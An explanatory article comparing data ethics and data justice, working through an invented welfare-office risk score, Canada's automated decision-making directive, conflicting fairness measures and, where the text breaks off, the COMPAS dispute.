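# Data ethics and data justice: ethics codes and structural approaches to the harms of data systems

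## What data ethics and data justice mean

Data ethics and data justice are two approaches to the harm that organisations can do when they collect data about people and act on it. Data ethics is the study and practice of judging right and wrong in how data is collected, analysed and used, usually through principles, codes of conduct and reviews. In data justice, researchers and activists judge a data system by its role in social inequality and the distribution of power. The two approaches overlap a good deal, but they can lead to different judgments about the same case.

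Suppose a city welfare office gets 50,000 applications a year and has enough investigators to look closely at 2,000 of them. Caseworkers have so far picked the 2,000 by hunch. A company now offers the office software that uses old case files to give each applicant a risk score, which predicts how likely the application is to contain an error. The office would investigate the 2,000 applications with the highest scores.

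A competent data protection officer would start with the data and the model, asking whether the old files are accurate and whether applicants agreed to this use of their records or some law permits it. The officer would also ask whether the score wrongly flags single mothers or immigrants more often than other people, and whether a caseworker can explain a high score to the person who got it. If an answer is bad, the project team can usually respond by cleaning the files, changing the form or retraining the model, and the project goes on.

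A claimants' union would probably first ask why the office scores poor people when the city has no comparable score for landlords who underpay their property tax. It would probably also ask who requested the software, who owns it, who decided that it should look for overpayments and ignore cases where the office pays too little, and whether someone who needs the money for food may refuse to take part. More accurate files wouldn't answer these questions. Good answers would still leave the officer's questions open, because claimants could vote for the score and still be harmed by a file that mixes up two people with the same name.

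Some facts matter to both data ethics and data justice. The old files record errors only where investigators looked, which may have been mostly in two poor districts. A statistician would treat that as a sampling problem and try to correct for it. The union would want to know why investigators spent twenty years in those districts and whether they should keep going there.

### The terms

Both sets of questions stem from datafication, the turning of social life into data that institutions collect, analyse and act on. In the welfare office, a missed appointment or a change of address is entered in a table and changes a score. Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, add that organisations very often quantify human life for its economic value.

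The data protection officer is taking a procedural approach, which aims to prevent harm by prescribing steps that people or organisations must follow, such as codes, checklists, reviews and audits. The union is taking a structural approach, which explains the harm and tries to remedy it through institutions, laws, ownership and social position, rather than only through the acts of individuals or the flaws of one system. A structural account can apply even if nobody in the welfare office wishes claimants ill. The legislature sets a fraud target, the manager meets it, the company sells what the manager wants to buy, and investigators go to the same districts again.

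"Procedural" can mislead here, because philosophers use the word differently. Critics who call data ethics "procedural" are objecting to codes and reviews, not to procedural justice as John Rawls described it. In what Rawls called pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the right result; a result is just because people actually followed a fair procedure to reach it, as in a fair lottery. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) applies that idea to algorithms and notes that Rawls's main subject was the structure of social institutions. The most famous theory of procedural justice is therefore structural in the vocabulary used here.

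### Two origins

Data ethics grew partly out of research ethics, the rules on consent and review that universities apply to studies of people. These rules are meant for researchers who meet their subjects, but a researcher can download a million public posts without meeting anyone who wrote them. *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, a white paper by Metcalf, Keller and boyd from two years of meetings among researchers, describes a mismatch between the new "big data" work and the familiar concepts and infrastructures of science and engineering.

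Data ethics also grew out of computer ethics. Hasselbalch (2019) recounts in *Making sense of data ethics* that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were sorting kinds of computer bias in 1996, with examples from flight reservations and from software that assigned medical graduates to their first jobs. Twenty years later, Floridi and Taddeo (2016) presented data ethics in *What is data ethics?* as a new branch of ethics that studies the moral problems of data, algorithms and the practices around them. The paper drew on a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to an Oxford Internet Institute press release also titled *What is data ethics?* (2016).

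Policymakers were also using the term by then. European governments and agencies set up data ethics committees around the time the EU was finishing its General Data Protection Regulation, and even their members were unsure what the committees should add to the newly passed law. Hasselbalch, who sat on two such bodies, remembers the tweet "Where are the ethicists?" from a Brussels panel in January 2018.

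Data justice came out of an argument about privacy. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which showed how much of the public's everyday communication American and British agencies were collecting. Campaigners responded with encryption tools, lawsuits and lobbying for data protection. In *Towards data justice?*, Dencik, Hintz and Cable (2016) call this response "techno-legal". To find out whether it reached activists who worked on other issues, they interviewed eleven people between March and June 2015 from British groups including Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Muslim Council of Wales and a housing organisation.

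The leaks surprised few of the activists, and only Greenpeace had rebuilt its communications as a direct result. Several thought encryption fit poorly with being an open, public movement. Others saw surveillance as a job for specialists. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," an anti-fracking activist told the researchers. Eleven interviews, mainly with the researchers' existing contacts, can't show how common these attitudes were, but they make a gap between concern about surveillance and these groups' own campaigns believable. Dencik and colleagues proposed "data justice" as the name for closing that gap by treating surveillance as part of the groups' existing struggles over work, welfare and discrimination.

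They also objected to the privacy frame itself. Digital rights groups often treated targeted surveillance as the harmless alternative to mass surveillance, but its targets are usually minorities and activists. Agencies and companies that look for patterns sort people into groups, so a person's right over her own file addresses only part of what happens. In the welfare office, an applicant's score depends on what thousands of earlier applicants did, so her own consent changes very little.

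In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a review from the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) count three separate proposals of the term "data justice" between 2014 and 2016: by Johnson on open data, by Heeks and Renken on international development, and by Dencik, Hintz and Cable. According to the review, these early writers shared a frustration with rights that assume a harm is visible and that one person can seek a remedy for it.

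Taylor's *What is data justice?* (2017) drew the proposals together. It defines data justice as fairness in "the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce, and bases it on three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination. Too little or too much visibility can harm people. For example, a claimant may lose money she is owed if she has no records, or may be investigated if she has too many. In the interview *Global Data Justice*, Taylor describes this as a tension between the right to be counted and the right to be left alone, and asks who gets to settle it.

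### D'Ignazio and Klein's table

*Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, a chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020), sets out the contrast in a table headed "From data ethics to data justice", after comparing two maps of Detroit. In 1939 the city's Board of Commerce and a federal agency mapped the risk of lending in each neighbourhood and coloured every Black neighbourhood red; banks then refused mortgages there. In 1971 Gwendolyn Warren, a young Black organiser, worked with local young people and academic geographers to map the places where commuters' cars had killed Black children. The maps differ in who made them and for whom, but a check of their technique would not show this, because both use ordinary cartography with a legend and a key.

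The first two columns below are D'Ignazio and Klein's. The third applies the right-hand concept to the invented office.

| Concepts That Secure Power | Concepts That Challenge Power | A question for the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice | What does the office owe the people it scores? |
| Bias | Oppression | Why did the old case files come out lopsided? |
| Fairness | Equity | What have earlier rules already cost these applicants? |
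| Accountability | Co-liberation | What would claimants and caseworkers build together? |
| Transparency | Reflexivity | Who designed the score, and what could they not see? |
| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture, and context | Why do evictions cluster in some districts? |

According to the table, the concepts on the left secure power because they locate the source of a problem in individuals or technical systems, while those on the right challenge power because they start from structural differences in power and work to dismantle them. The top row, ethics and justice, summarizes this contrast, and the other five rows add detail.

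The second row pairs bias, which an auditor can find in a caseworker or a dataset, with oppression, the lasting pattern of advantage and disadvantage that keeps producing bias. As an example, D'Ignazio and Klein cite Virginia Eubanks on New York's Welfare Management System of the early 1970s. Its designers understood discrimination as personal bias, so they took decisions away from people. In practice, rigid automated criteria often replaced social workers, many of them women of colour, who could listen and bend a rule.

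In the fairness row, D'Ignazio and Klein say that equality treats people according to how things stand now, at t = 0, so whoever is ahead stays ahead, while equity also takes the past into account. In an example they borrow from the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, a university that shut women out for decades might, under equity, count an entering class that is 90 percent women and people of colour as fair. Many readers will object to that, and it is useful to make the disagreement explicit because the word "fairness" on its own tends to hide it.

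Accountability means that somebody answers for a harm, generally after it has happened. Co-liberation, the hardest of the six to define, is the idea that dominant groups also have something to gain from ending oppression, and should therefore work with the people it hurts as partners rather than as recipients of charity. D'Ignazio and Klein would judge a project by the trust it built and by how far those with resources shared them. They admit that these criteria are "a little more squishy" than the usual ones but insist that people can still measure them. They don't offer a scale, though an office manager could reasonably expect one.

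Transparency is openness about methods, while reflexivity is a designer's willingness to examine and answer for their own position. The chapter's example is Our Data Bodies, a research project in three US cities that began with data profiling in general and switched to surveillance because residents kept raising it. Understanding an algorithm is also different from understanding the history behind its inputs. Many US courts use a risk score that draws on a 137-question form, and one of the questions is whether the defendant was ever suspended from school. Reading the algorithm reveals how much a suspension counts, but it takes some history to know that American schools punish Black children more harshly for the same minor offences.

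An earlier draft, which the research blog Data Smart Schools reproduced in February 2019, had the same six rows under different headings. The left column was headed "Concepts Which Uphold 'Imagined Objectivity'", and the right column was for concepts that strengthen "real objectivity". Imagined objectivity is the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's phrase for the mistaken belief that data and software are less partial than people. The criticism in the draft was therefore that the ethics vocabulary encourages this belief, whereas the criticism in the published version is that it keeps powerful people in power. The published claim is bolder, and it needs evidence about what codes, audits and fairness measures do in practice.

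The text around the table is milder than the heading. D'Ignazio and Klein call the left-hand concepts a step forward and say technical fixes are sometimes necessary. They agree that ethics has a place in data science and that people should address bias in datasets, but they argue that these concepts are "inadequate on their own" to account for the root causes of oppression. Anyone who sees only the table, on a slide for instance, will come away with a harsher view than D'Ignazio and Klein hold.

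### A disputed border

They introduce the right-hand column as a set of ideals to guide "data ethics work", which makes data justice sound like a reform of data ethics rather than a rival to it. Taylor similarly writes that an idea of data justice is necessary "to determine ethical paths through a datafying world". In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) return to their principles and call for evaluations of AI systems before release, a familiar procedural tool, but ask that an analysis of power accompany them.

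Some work in data ethics also addresses power and social structure. Hasselbalch proposes a "data ethics of power" to expose who gains power from large collections of data and to shift the balance. Birhane and colleagues (2022), writing within AI ethics, argue in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* that debiasing locates the problem in the dataset and draws attention away from society. Floridi and Taddeo themselves called for a "macroethics", one overall framework in place of narrow, ad hoc fixes. Green thinks a perfectly accurate and fair risk score can still prop up an unjust practice, but notes in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) that what data scientists call ethics is only one version of the academic subject.

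Much of the criticism of data ethics, and the severest, is aimed at technology firms' own initiatives. This is one of four strands that Dencik (2025) distinguishes in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, alongside academic philosophy, applied work with companies, and civil society advocacy. The firms' codes guide individual practitioners and, in Dencik's judgement, amount to box-ticking that never reaches "fundamental questions of premise". In *Data justice*, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) report the broader charge that data ethics offers "procedural safeguards" that leave the distribution of power unchanged, though they also acknowledge that ethics and justice have traditionally been closely connected.

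Data justice now includes procedures too. The Turing review warns against reducing data justice to abstract principles or prescriptions, but the project that produced it also issued *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers. The review includes a small survey that shows how loosely people use the terms. Leslie and colleagues asked 28 respondents, most of them with advanced degrees, for three words that define data justice, and "ethics" was among the ten most common. They then showed the respondents examples of data justice activism and asked again. This time "ethics" was not in the top ten, but "power" was new to the list. So was "transparency", which D'Ignazio and Klein had grouped with ethics.

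The labels are a poor guide to what anyone is proposing. Asking what a given review, code or campaign can change is more informative. A panel of claimants with the authority to reject the welfare office's risk score would be a procedure that also redistributes power. Participation can also be empty, and some of the criticism of it comes from within the field. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari objects that many data justice projects rely on participatory "solutions" and rarely discuss what these could mean under an authoritarian government. Even in a democracy, the office could hold public meetings about the score and still buy the software, whatever people said.

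## The case for ethics codes and review procedures

Most defenders of ethics codes and reviews would agree that a public meeting with no power over a purchase changes little. They worry that a useful project can fail, or hurt people, because nobody asked the right questions early enough. Floridi and Taddeo's example in *What is data ethics?* is care.data, a plan to copy the records of English family doctors into a national database. An Act of Parliament had given the health service the power to collect them, but many patients and doctors objected, and the government closed the programme in 2016. Floridi and Taddeo also fear that lawmakers will make the opposite mistake and protect individual rights so rigidly that they cripple research of value to everyone. They see data ethics as a way to avoid both public rejection and legal prohibition. This starting point favours going ahead with a project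 in some form, which the claimants' union might not accept.

### Data, algorithms and practices

Floridi and Taddeo divide the field into the ethics of data, of algorithms and of practices. The ethics of data covers the collection and analysis of large datasets, including the risk that someone will identify individuals by linking files. The ethics of algorithms covers their design and auditing, and who is responsible for unforeseen consequences. The ethics of practices covers the duties of the people and organisations in charge, especially over consent, privacy and secondary use (using data for something other than its original purpose).

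They treat the three as axes rather than separate categories because most problems involve all three. Suppose the welfare office feeds old housing applications into its risk score. Linking the files is a problem of data, the patterns the score picks up from them are a problem of algorithms, and using a request for housing to look for fraud is a problem of practices. An office that dealt only with the algorithm would miss the problems of data and practices.

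The scheme can also cover harm to groups. Floridi and Taddeo warn that an organisation can identify a type of person, and discriminate against it, even when the data contains no names. Dencik and colleagues made a similar point in criticising the privacy frame, so writers on data ethics had at least noticed the problem by 2016.

Floridi and Taddeo call their overall framework a "macroethics", but engineering ethicists such as Joseph Herkert use the word differently, in contrast to "microethics". In their usage, microethics concerns the conduct of individuals and relations inside a profession, while macroethics concerns the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. If an analyst at the welfare office deletes an awkward test result, that is a microethical problem. Whether any benefits agency should score its applicants, and who should decide that, are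 macroethical questions.

Many ethics efforts in the technology sector focus on individuals. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, recall that for years Google's motto "don't be evil" meant, in practice, not doing what its co-founder Sergey Brin considered evil. They find the same focus in computing courses that teach students to be more ethical people. Neither approach holds a whole organisation or industry accountable. The complaint that data ethics is only about personal virtue therefore applies to many codes, but not to the field as a whole.

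### What the guidelines took from medicine

Much of the vocabulary of data ethics comes from medical research. In the 1970s a US national commission on research with human subjects wrote the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, which researchers do mainly by obtaining informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible, so a review board weighs risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission warned researchers against picking welfare patients or prisoners simply because they were easy to reach.

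These principles reappear, somewhat altered, in guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of them, government agencies 18 and a federation of trade unions one. Respect for persons appears mainly as freedom and autonomy, which were in 34 documents. Beneficence appeared in 41 and its other half, avoiding harm, in 60. Transparency, which isn't one of the Belmont principles, was the most common, appearing in 73. Responsibility appeared in 60 documents, privacy in 47 and solidarity in only 6.

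Justice and fairness appeared in 68 documents, which mostly described justice as fairness and as preventing or reducing unwanted bias and discrimination. Companies mentioned discrimination much less than fairness or bias. Some documents recommended a right to appeal or fair access to the benefits of AI, and public bodies often discussed jobs and democracy. A few recommended government action or a larger role for civil society. Jobin and colleagues counted all of this under one heading, from cleaner training data to the distribution of benefits, so the figure of 68 overstates how far the documents agree.

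The shift changes what a reviewer would ask about the welfare office. Under the Belmont version of justice, the reviewer would ask why poor applicants should carry the risk of this experiment at all, while a reviewer focused on bias control would ask whether the score treats poor applicants alike.

The number of guidelines has grown since then. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues gathered a sample of 200 documents for *Worldwide AI Ethics* in 2023.

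### One project through a Canadian review

An office manager can't work out from a list of principles which steps to take. Canada has one of the more detailed review procedures, so suppose the welfare office belongs to a Canadian federal department. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* would then apply to its risk score, because the directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

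The directive takes its principles of transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness from administrative law. The department has to consult its lawyers before it starts building the score. The lawyers can advise against it, but the assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, decides whether to drop it.

**Impact assessment.** The project team then fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can total 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 of these, while the section on the project, which includes the reasons for automating, is worth up to 22. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels. A team that earns at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points may reduce its risk score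 by 15 percent.

If the welfare score gets 98 risk points, or 58 percent, it is at Level III, and it stays there with 59 mitigation points. With 60, its risk score falls to 83.3, or 49 percent, and the system drops to Level II, where the rules are lighter. Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a project look safer. No score automatically rules a project out, though the assistant deputy minister can still stop it at this stage.

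**Documentation.** The department has to assemble its documentation before an outside expert can review the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests including the origin and known defects of the data, the other models the team considered, and the results of bias tests. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, last updated in December 2025, recommends recording similar information in datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. An accurate datasheet for the welfare office would show that most of the recorded errors came from two districts. These records give nobody a new power to stop the project, but the directive requires the department to keep a right to inspect and test a supplier's software. If the supplier refuses, the department can't buy from it under the directive.

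Systems at Level II or above need a review by at least one qualified expert. The reviewer may come from a university, another government body, a union or a private firm, or the department may use an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat. The department picks the reviewer and may pay for the work. The reviewer first checks the questionnaire, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The final report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. Only officials can stop the project, but the reviewer can delay it and embarrass the department, because the department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

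Approval comes with conditions that depend on the impact level. The table lists the main ones. Its entries on approval and human decisions follow the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision about a client | Extra approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | None |
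| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deputy head could therefore refuse the welfare score at Level III but would have no formal say at Level II. In the example above, one mitigation point determines which level applies.

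Shortly before launch, the team repeats the questionnaire to check that it describes the system as built, and publishes the result. The department then monitors outcomes and reviews the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), propose that departments also record complaints and every case in which a human overrides the system, and use these records to correct the system. The assistant deputy minister can switch the system off, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that breaks the directive. A claimant can challenge the decision in her own case but has no vote on the score.

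Other governments state the option of stopping more plainly. The Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* ends with a choice between continuing as planned, continuing with extra safeguards and stopping. According to the UK framework, the right choice may be not to use a system at all, although the framework recommends independent review only "where appropriate". In all these procedures, the organisation that wants the system keeps most of the power to refuse it.

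### Why defenders want written rules

The usual argument for codes is that they cover cases the law hasn't reached. Floridi calls this "soft ethics", which van Maanen (2022) explains in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* as guidance that goes beyond existing regulation while accepting the legal framework as legitimate. The closure of care.data supports the argument, since a legal power to collect records was not enough to make the plan acceptable. Delacroix and Wagner add a harm that legislation handles badly. When organisations keep a permanent record of a person's past and treat her according to the resulting profile, she may find it harder to change who she is. Data protection law can limit this harm, but it typically focuses on identifiable, sensitive decisions, and the harm may come from hundreds of small ones.

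Soft ethics is less useful when the law itself is the problem. If the legislature has set a harsh fraud target, a team that accepts the target as legitimate can only pursue it more carefully. Floridi's "hard ethics", which deals with rights and duties and helps to shape legislation, would at least let the team question the target.

Defenders also say that people who disagree about politics can share a code. The convergence that Jobin and colleagues found gives this some support. Public bodies and private firms had produced similar numbers of documents, and five principles each appeared in more than half. But no African or South American country had issued a document of its own, and the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice, so some of the agreement may be only on words such as "fairness".

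The experience of the commission that wrote the Belmont Report suggests a better version of the argument. The philosophers Albert Jonsen, a member, and Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to its staff, later recalled that commissioners with very different religious and educational backgrounds usually agreed on what to do in a specific case, but began to disagree when they turned to the principles behind it. Jonsen and Toulmin went on to champion reasoning from cases, so they aren't neutral witnesses, and van Maanen uses their story to argue against lists of principles. Still, their account is encouraging for review boards. A union official and a fraud manager may never agree about the welfare state, but they might agree that the office shouldn't cut off a woman's benefits because of a file about somebody else.

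A code can also give staff grounds to object. A manager with a deadline can ignore an analyst who merely thinks the office should test its score for bias. Under the Canadian directive, the analyst can point to a rule that requires such tests before launch, and a manager who skips them has to explain why. A few of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues analysed go further and encourage whistleblowing. Medicine has a stronger form of this protection. Delacroix and Wagner cite the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery, who argues that the law protects doctors' clinical freedom so that they can act on their professional values, not merely to prevent outside interference.

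That protection depends on a profession that enforces its own standards. Delacroix and Wagner point out that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing, calls violations inconsistent with membership but does not say clearly whether the association would expel anyone. A manager therefore has little reason to worry when an analyst cites such a code.

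The remaining argument is that people can improve a code with experience and later turn it into law. British medicine is again the model. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance mainly listed the misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration; after that, it also described good practice. The courts had long given professional standards legal force. Under a test from a 1957 case, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepted the practice as proper. Some lawyers say the courts abdicated their role by letting the profession judge itself, and the courts have since narrowed the test.

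In AI, too, voluntary guidelines came before legislation. The European Union's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, and the preamble to the AI Act of 2024 recalls their seven principles. Delacroix and Wagner had warned that the guidelines might weaken rights that Europeans already had by reducing them to slogans such as "do good". Legislation can also meet resistance. In June 2019 the government of Quebec proposed to license some kinds of software development as engineering. A coalition that included Microsoft lobbied for certification of "critical software" instead. Delacroix and Wagner thought the bill was too broad and would have started with a few high-risk uses, such as political campaigning.

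### Ethics without the slogans

By 2020 the word "ethical" had become suspect in this field, largely because of ethics washing, the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible while avoiding regulation. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against what she called "ethics bashing", treating a company's misuse of ethics as a reason to dismiss ethics altogether. Bietti has a point, since the charge of ethics washing is itself a moral one, and critics who give up on moral argument can no longer say that a company's ethics board is wrong, only that it is useless.

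Delacroix and Wagner defend ethics as an open question, "How should I / we live?", rather than a set of ready answers. They describe ethics as the law's "critical best friend". Law restrains powerful organisations that would otherwise narrow people's choices, and ethical argument keeps the law itself under examination. They reject the idea that more ethics must mean less law, or the reverse.

Van Maanen is more critical of the philosophers. He suspects that their fondness for principles and frameworks is one reason companies found data ethics so easy to misuse, and he thinks people who publish lists of principles bear some responsibility for what companies do with them. He still supports ethical practice, but wants it to start from a close study of the particular case, including its politics, and to learn from comparable cases. At the welfare office, this approach would include many of the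 union's questions about who ordered the score and why.

These arguments defend moral inquiry better than they defend codes. A person can accept everything Bietti says about ethics and still think a given company's principles are worthless. Delacroix and Wagner set three explicit conditions for supporting professional codes: professional bodies must be able to punish members who break the rules, laypeople must help work out the standards, and strong regulation must back both.

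## How bias in datasets and algorithms is measured and reduced

The Canadian directive requires a department to test its system for bias before launch, and the tester must first choose how to measure bias. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment by algorithms, have proposed many measures. Some of these measures conflict, so a system can pass one test and fail another on the same data.

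### Where bias gets in

A dataset may include too few people from some groups, which is a sampling problem. For years researchers tested face recognition on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, and one system reached 97.35 percent accuracy on it. But Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that about 78 percent of the faces were male and 84 percent were white. The developers gave no breakdown by race or sex, so the accuracy figure is little evidence of how well the system recognised Black women.

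Labels, the answers recorded for each case in the training data, can also be wrong. In the welfare office's old files, "no error" may only mean that nobody checked. Crime data has the same weakness because police arrest only some offenders, so some people recorded in a court dataset as not reoffending probably did. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics in which police had cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes.

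The choice of target matters even when the labels are right. A score built to detect overpayments will not identify claimants who were underpaid.

Bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the example of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. After one false match, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid installed the software mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, so even software that worked equally well on every face would still have exposed more non-white customers to false matches.

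### Counting the errors

Suppose the office tests its score on old applications, 1,000 from the north of the city and 1,000 from the south. Investigators had recorded errors in 100 northern and 200 southern applications, so the recorded base rates are 10 and 20 percent. A confusion matrix sorts the applications by their predicted and recorded outcomes.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, error recorded (true positive) | 60 | 120 |
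| Flagged, no error recorded (false positive) | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged, error recorded (false negative) | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no error recorded (true negative) | 840 | 680 |

The true positive rate is the share of faulty applications that the score flags. It is 60 percent in both areas (60 of 100 in the north and 120 of 200 in the south). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applications that are faulty, and it is 50 percent in both areas. The false positive rate is the share of applications without errors that the score flags. It is 6.7 percent in the north (60 of 900) and 15 percent in the south (120 of 800).

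Most of the common fairness measures compare numbers of this kind between groups.

| Measure | What must be equal | Result for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Precision | Equal (50% and 50%) |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Equal (60% and 60%) |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Unequal (6.7% and 15%) |
| Equalised odds, or error rate balance | True and false positive rates | Unequal |
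| Statistical or demographic parity | Share of people flagged | Unequal (12% and 24%) |

Calibration applies to the whole scale rather than to one cutoff. If the score is calibrated, northern and southern applicants who both score 7 have the same chance of an error. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group. To check this, the office would need a theory of what else in her file would have been different, which a table of counts doesn't provide.

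In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) examined 45 literature reviews in software engineering. All 45 described fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system, which has the advantage that engineers can test for it. Valença and de Souza Santos object that a team can satisfy these measures of fairness without addressing what caused the discrimination.

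### Why the measures conflict

The office's score looks fair to a manager because half of the flags in each area are correct. But an honest applicant in the south is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant in the north. The engineers can't equalise the false positive rates without changing something else.

The reason is arithmetic. Take a group of n people with base rate p, and write TPR for the true positive rate, PPV for precision and FPR for the false positive rate. There are n × p people with an error, and the score catches n × p × TPR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is n × p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by the n × (1 − p) people without an error gives:

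**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR**

For the north, the false positive rate is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.6, or 6.7 percent. For the south, it is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.6, or 15 percent. The rates differ only because p does. If some flags are right and some are wrong, and two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. Chouldechova published the equation with one minus the false negative rate in place of TPR.

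*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any cutoff. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out to have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out not to have it. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. It can nearly meet them only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including a caseworker's judgement.

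Someone therefore has to choose which inequality to accept, although Ben Green argues for questioning the decision and the social conditions that produce the dilemma.

### What engineers can change

Engineers can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can collect more data about people whom the dataset under-represents, or reweight the existing cases, as Amsterdam did for a welfare fraud model. For example, a welfare office whose files show a higher error rate in its southern area than in its northern one could count each faulty northern application as 1.5 cases and each faulty southern one as 0.75, with small adjustments to the others. Both areas would then have an error rate of 15 percent in the training data, and the model would be less likely to associate a southern address with errors.

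During training, a program normally searches for the settings that produce the fewest or least serious mistakes. Engineers can add a penalty that grows with, for instance, the gap in false positive rates between groups. Training then produces a program with a smaller gap but some extra mistakes, and the engineers control how many by setting the size of the penalty.

After training, they can leave the model alone and move the cutoff above which the office investigates. Chouldechova describes three possible compromises:

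- Keep precision equal and equalise the false positive rates. To bring the southern rate down to 6.7 percent at 50 percent precision, the office would have to let the southern true positive rate fall to about 27 percent. It would catch 53 of the 200 faulty applications instead of 120.
- Keep precision and the true positive rates equal, and accept different false positive rates, as the office does now.
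- Equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If the office could reach a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both areas, 40 percent of northern flags and 60 percent of southern flags would be right.

Chouldechova thinks the last option may be the best, at least in some cases, and notes that a separate cutoff for each group can achieve it. Separate cutoffs treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which violates formal equality and may break discrimination law. Kleinberg and colleagues also worry that if the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group, the people who use it have an incentive to take the group into account themselves.

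### When the records create the difference

So far, this example has treated the recorded errors as the real ones. Suppose instead that 200 applications in each area are really faulty. Investigators checked every faulty application in the south but only half of those in the north, and the office counted the unchecked ones as clean. The files then contain 100 northern and 200 southern errors, the same numbers as in the confusion matrix, but the difference in base rates comes entirely from unequal checking.

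The 100 undiscovered northern errors are among the 900 applications that the office recorded as clean, so some of the 60 northerners counted as false positives may have filed faulty applications. If none of them did, the score caught 60 of the 200 real errors in the north. If all of them did, it caught 120 and wrongly flagged nobody there. The real northern false positive rate could be anything from 0 to 7.5 percent, and the office can't narrow that range using the old files. Either way, the score is at least twice as likely to flag an honest applicant in the south as in the north.

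The equation is correct, but the office used the wrong value for p. When the real base rates are equal, the equation doesn't require the false positive rates to differ, so a score trained on complete records could in principle satisfy all the measures in the table.

Reweighting doesn't solve this. It would give both areas the same error rate in training, but the model would still learn from 100 faulty northern applications with the label "no error". The office could instead have investigators check a random sample from each area, whatever the score, and compare the results. This costs money and puts more honest people through an investigation. The results might also show that the real rates differ, since unequal scrutiny doesn't prove that the groups are the same.

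### The COMPAS dispute

The public learned of the conflict from a dispute about COMPAS, the American court risk score that draws on the 137-question form. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* described how courts use such scores in decisions about who goes free, including when they set bond amounts. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend.

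Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

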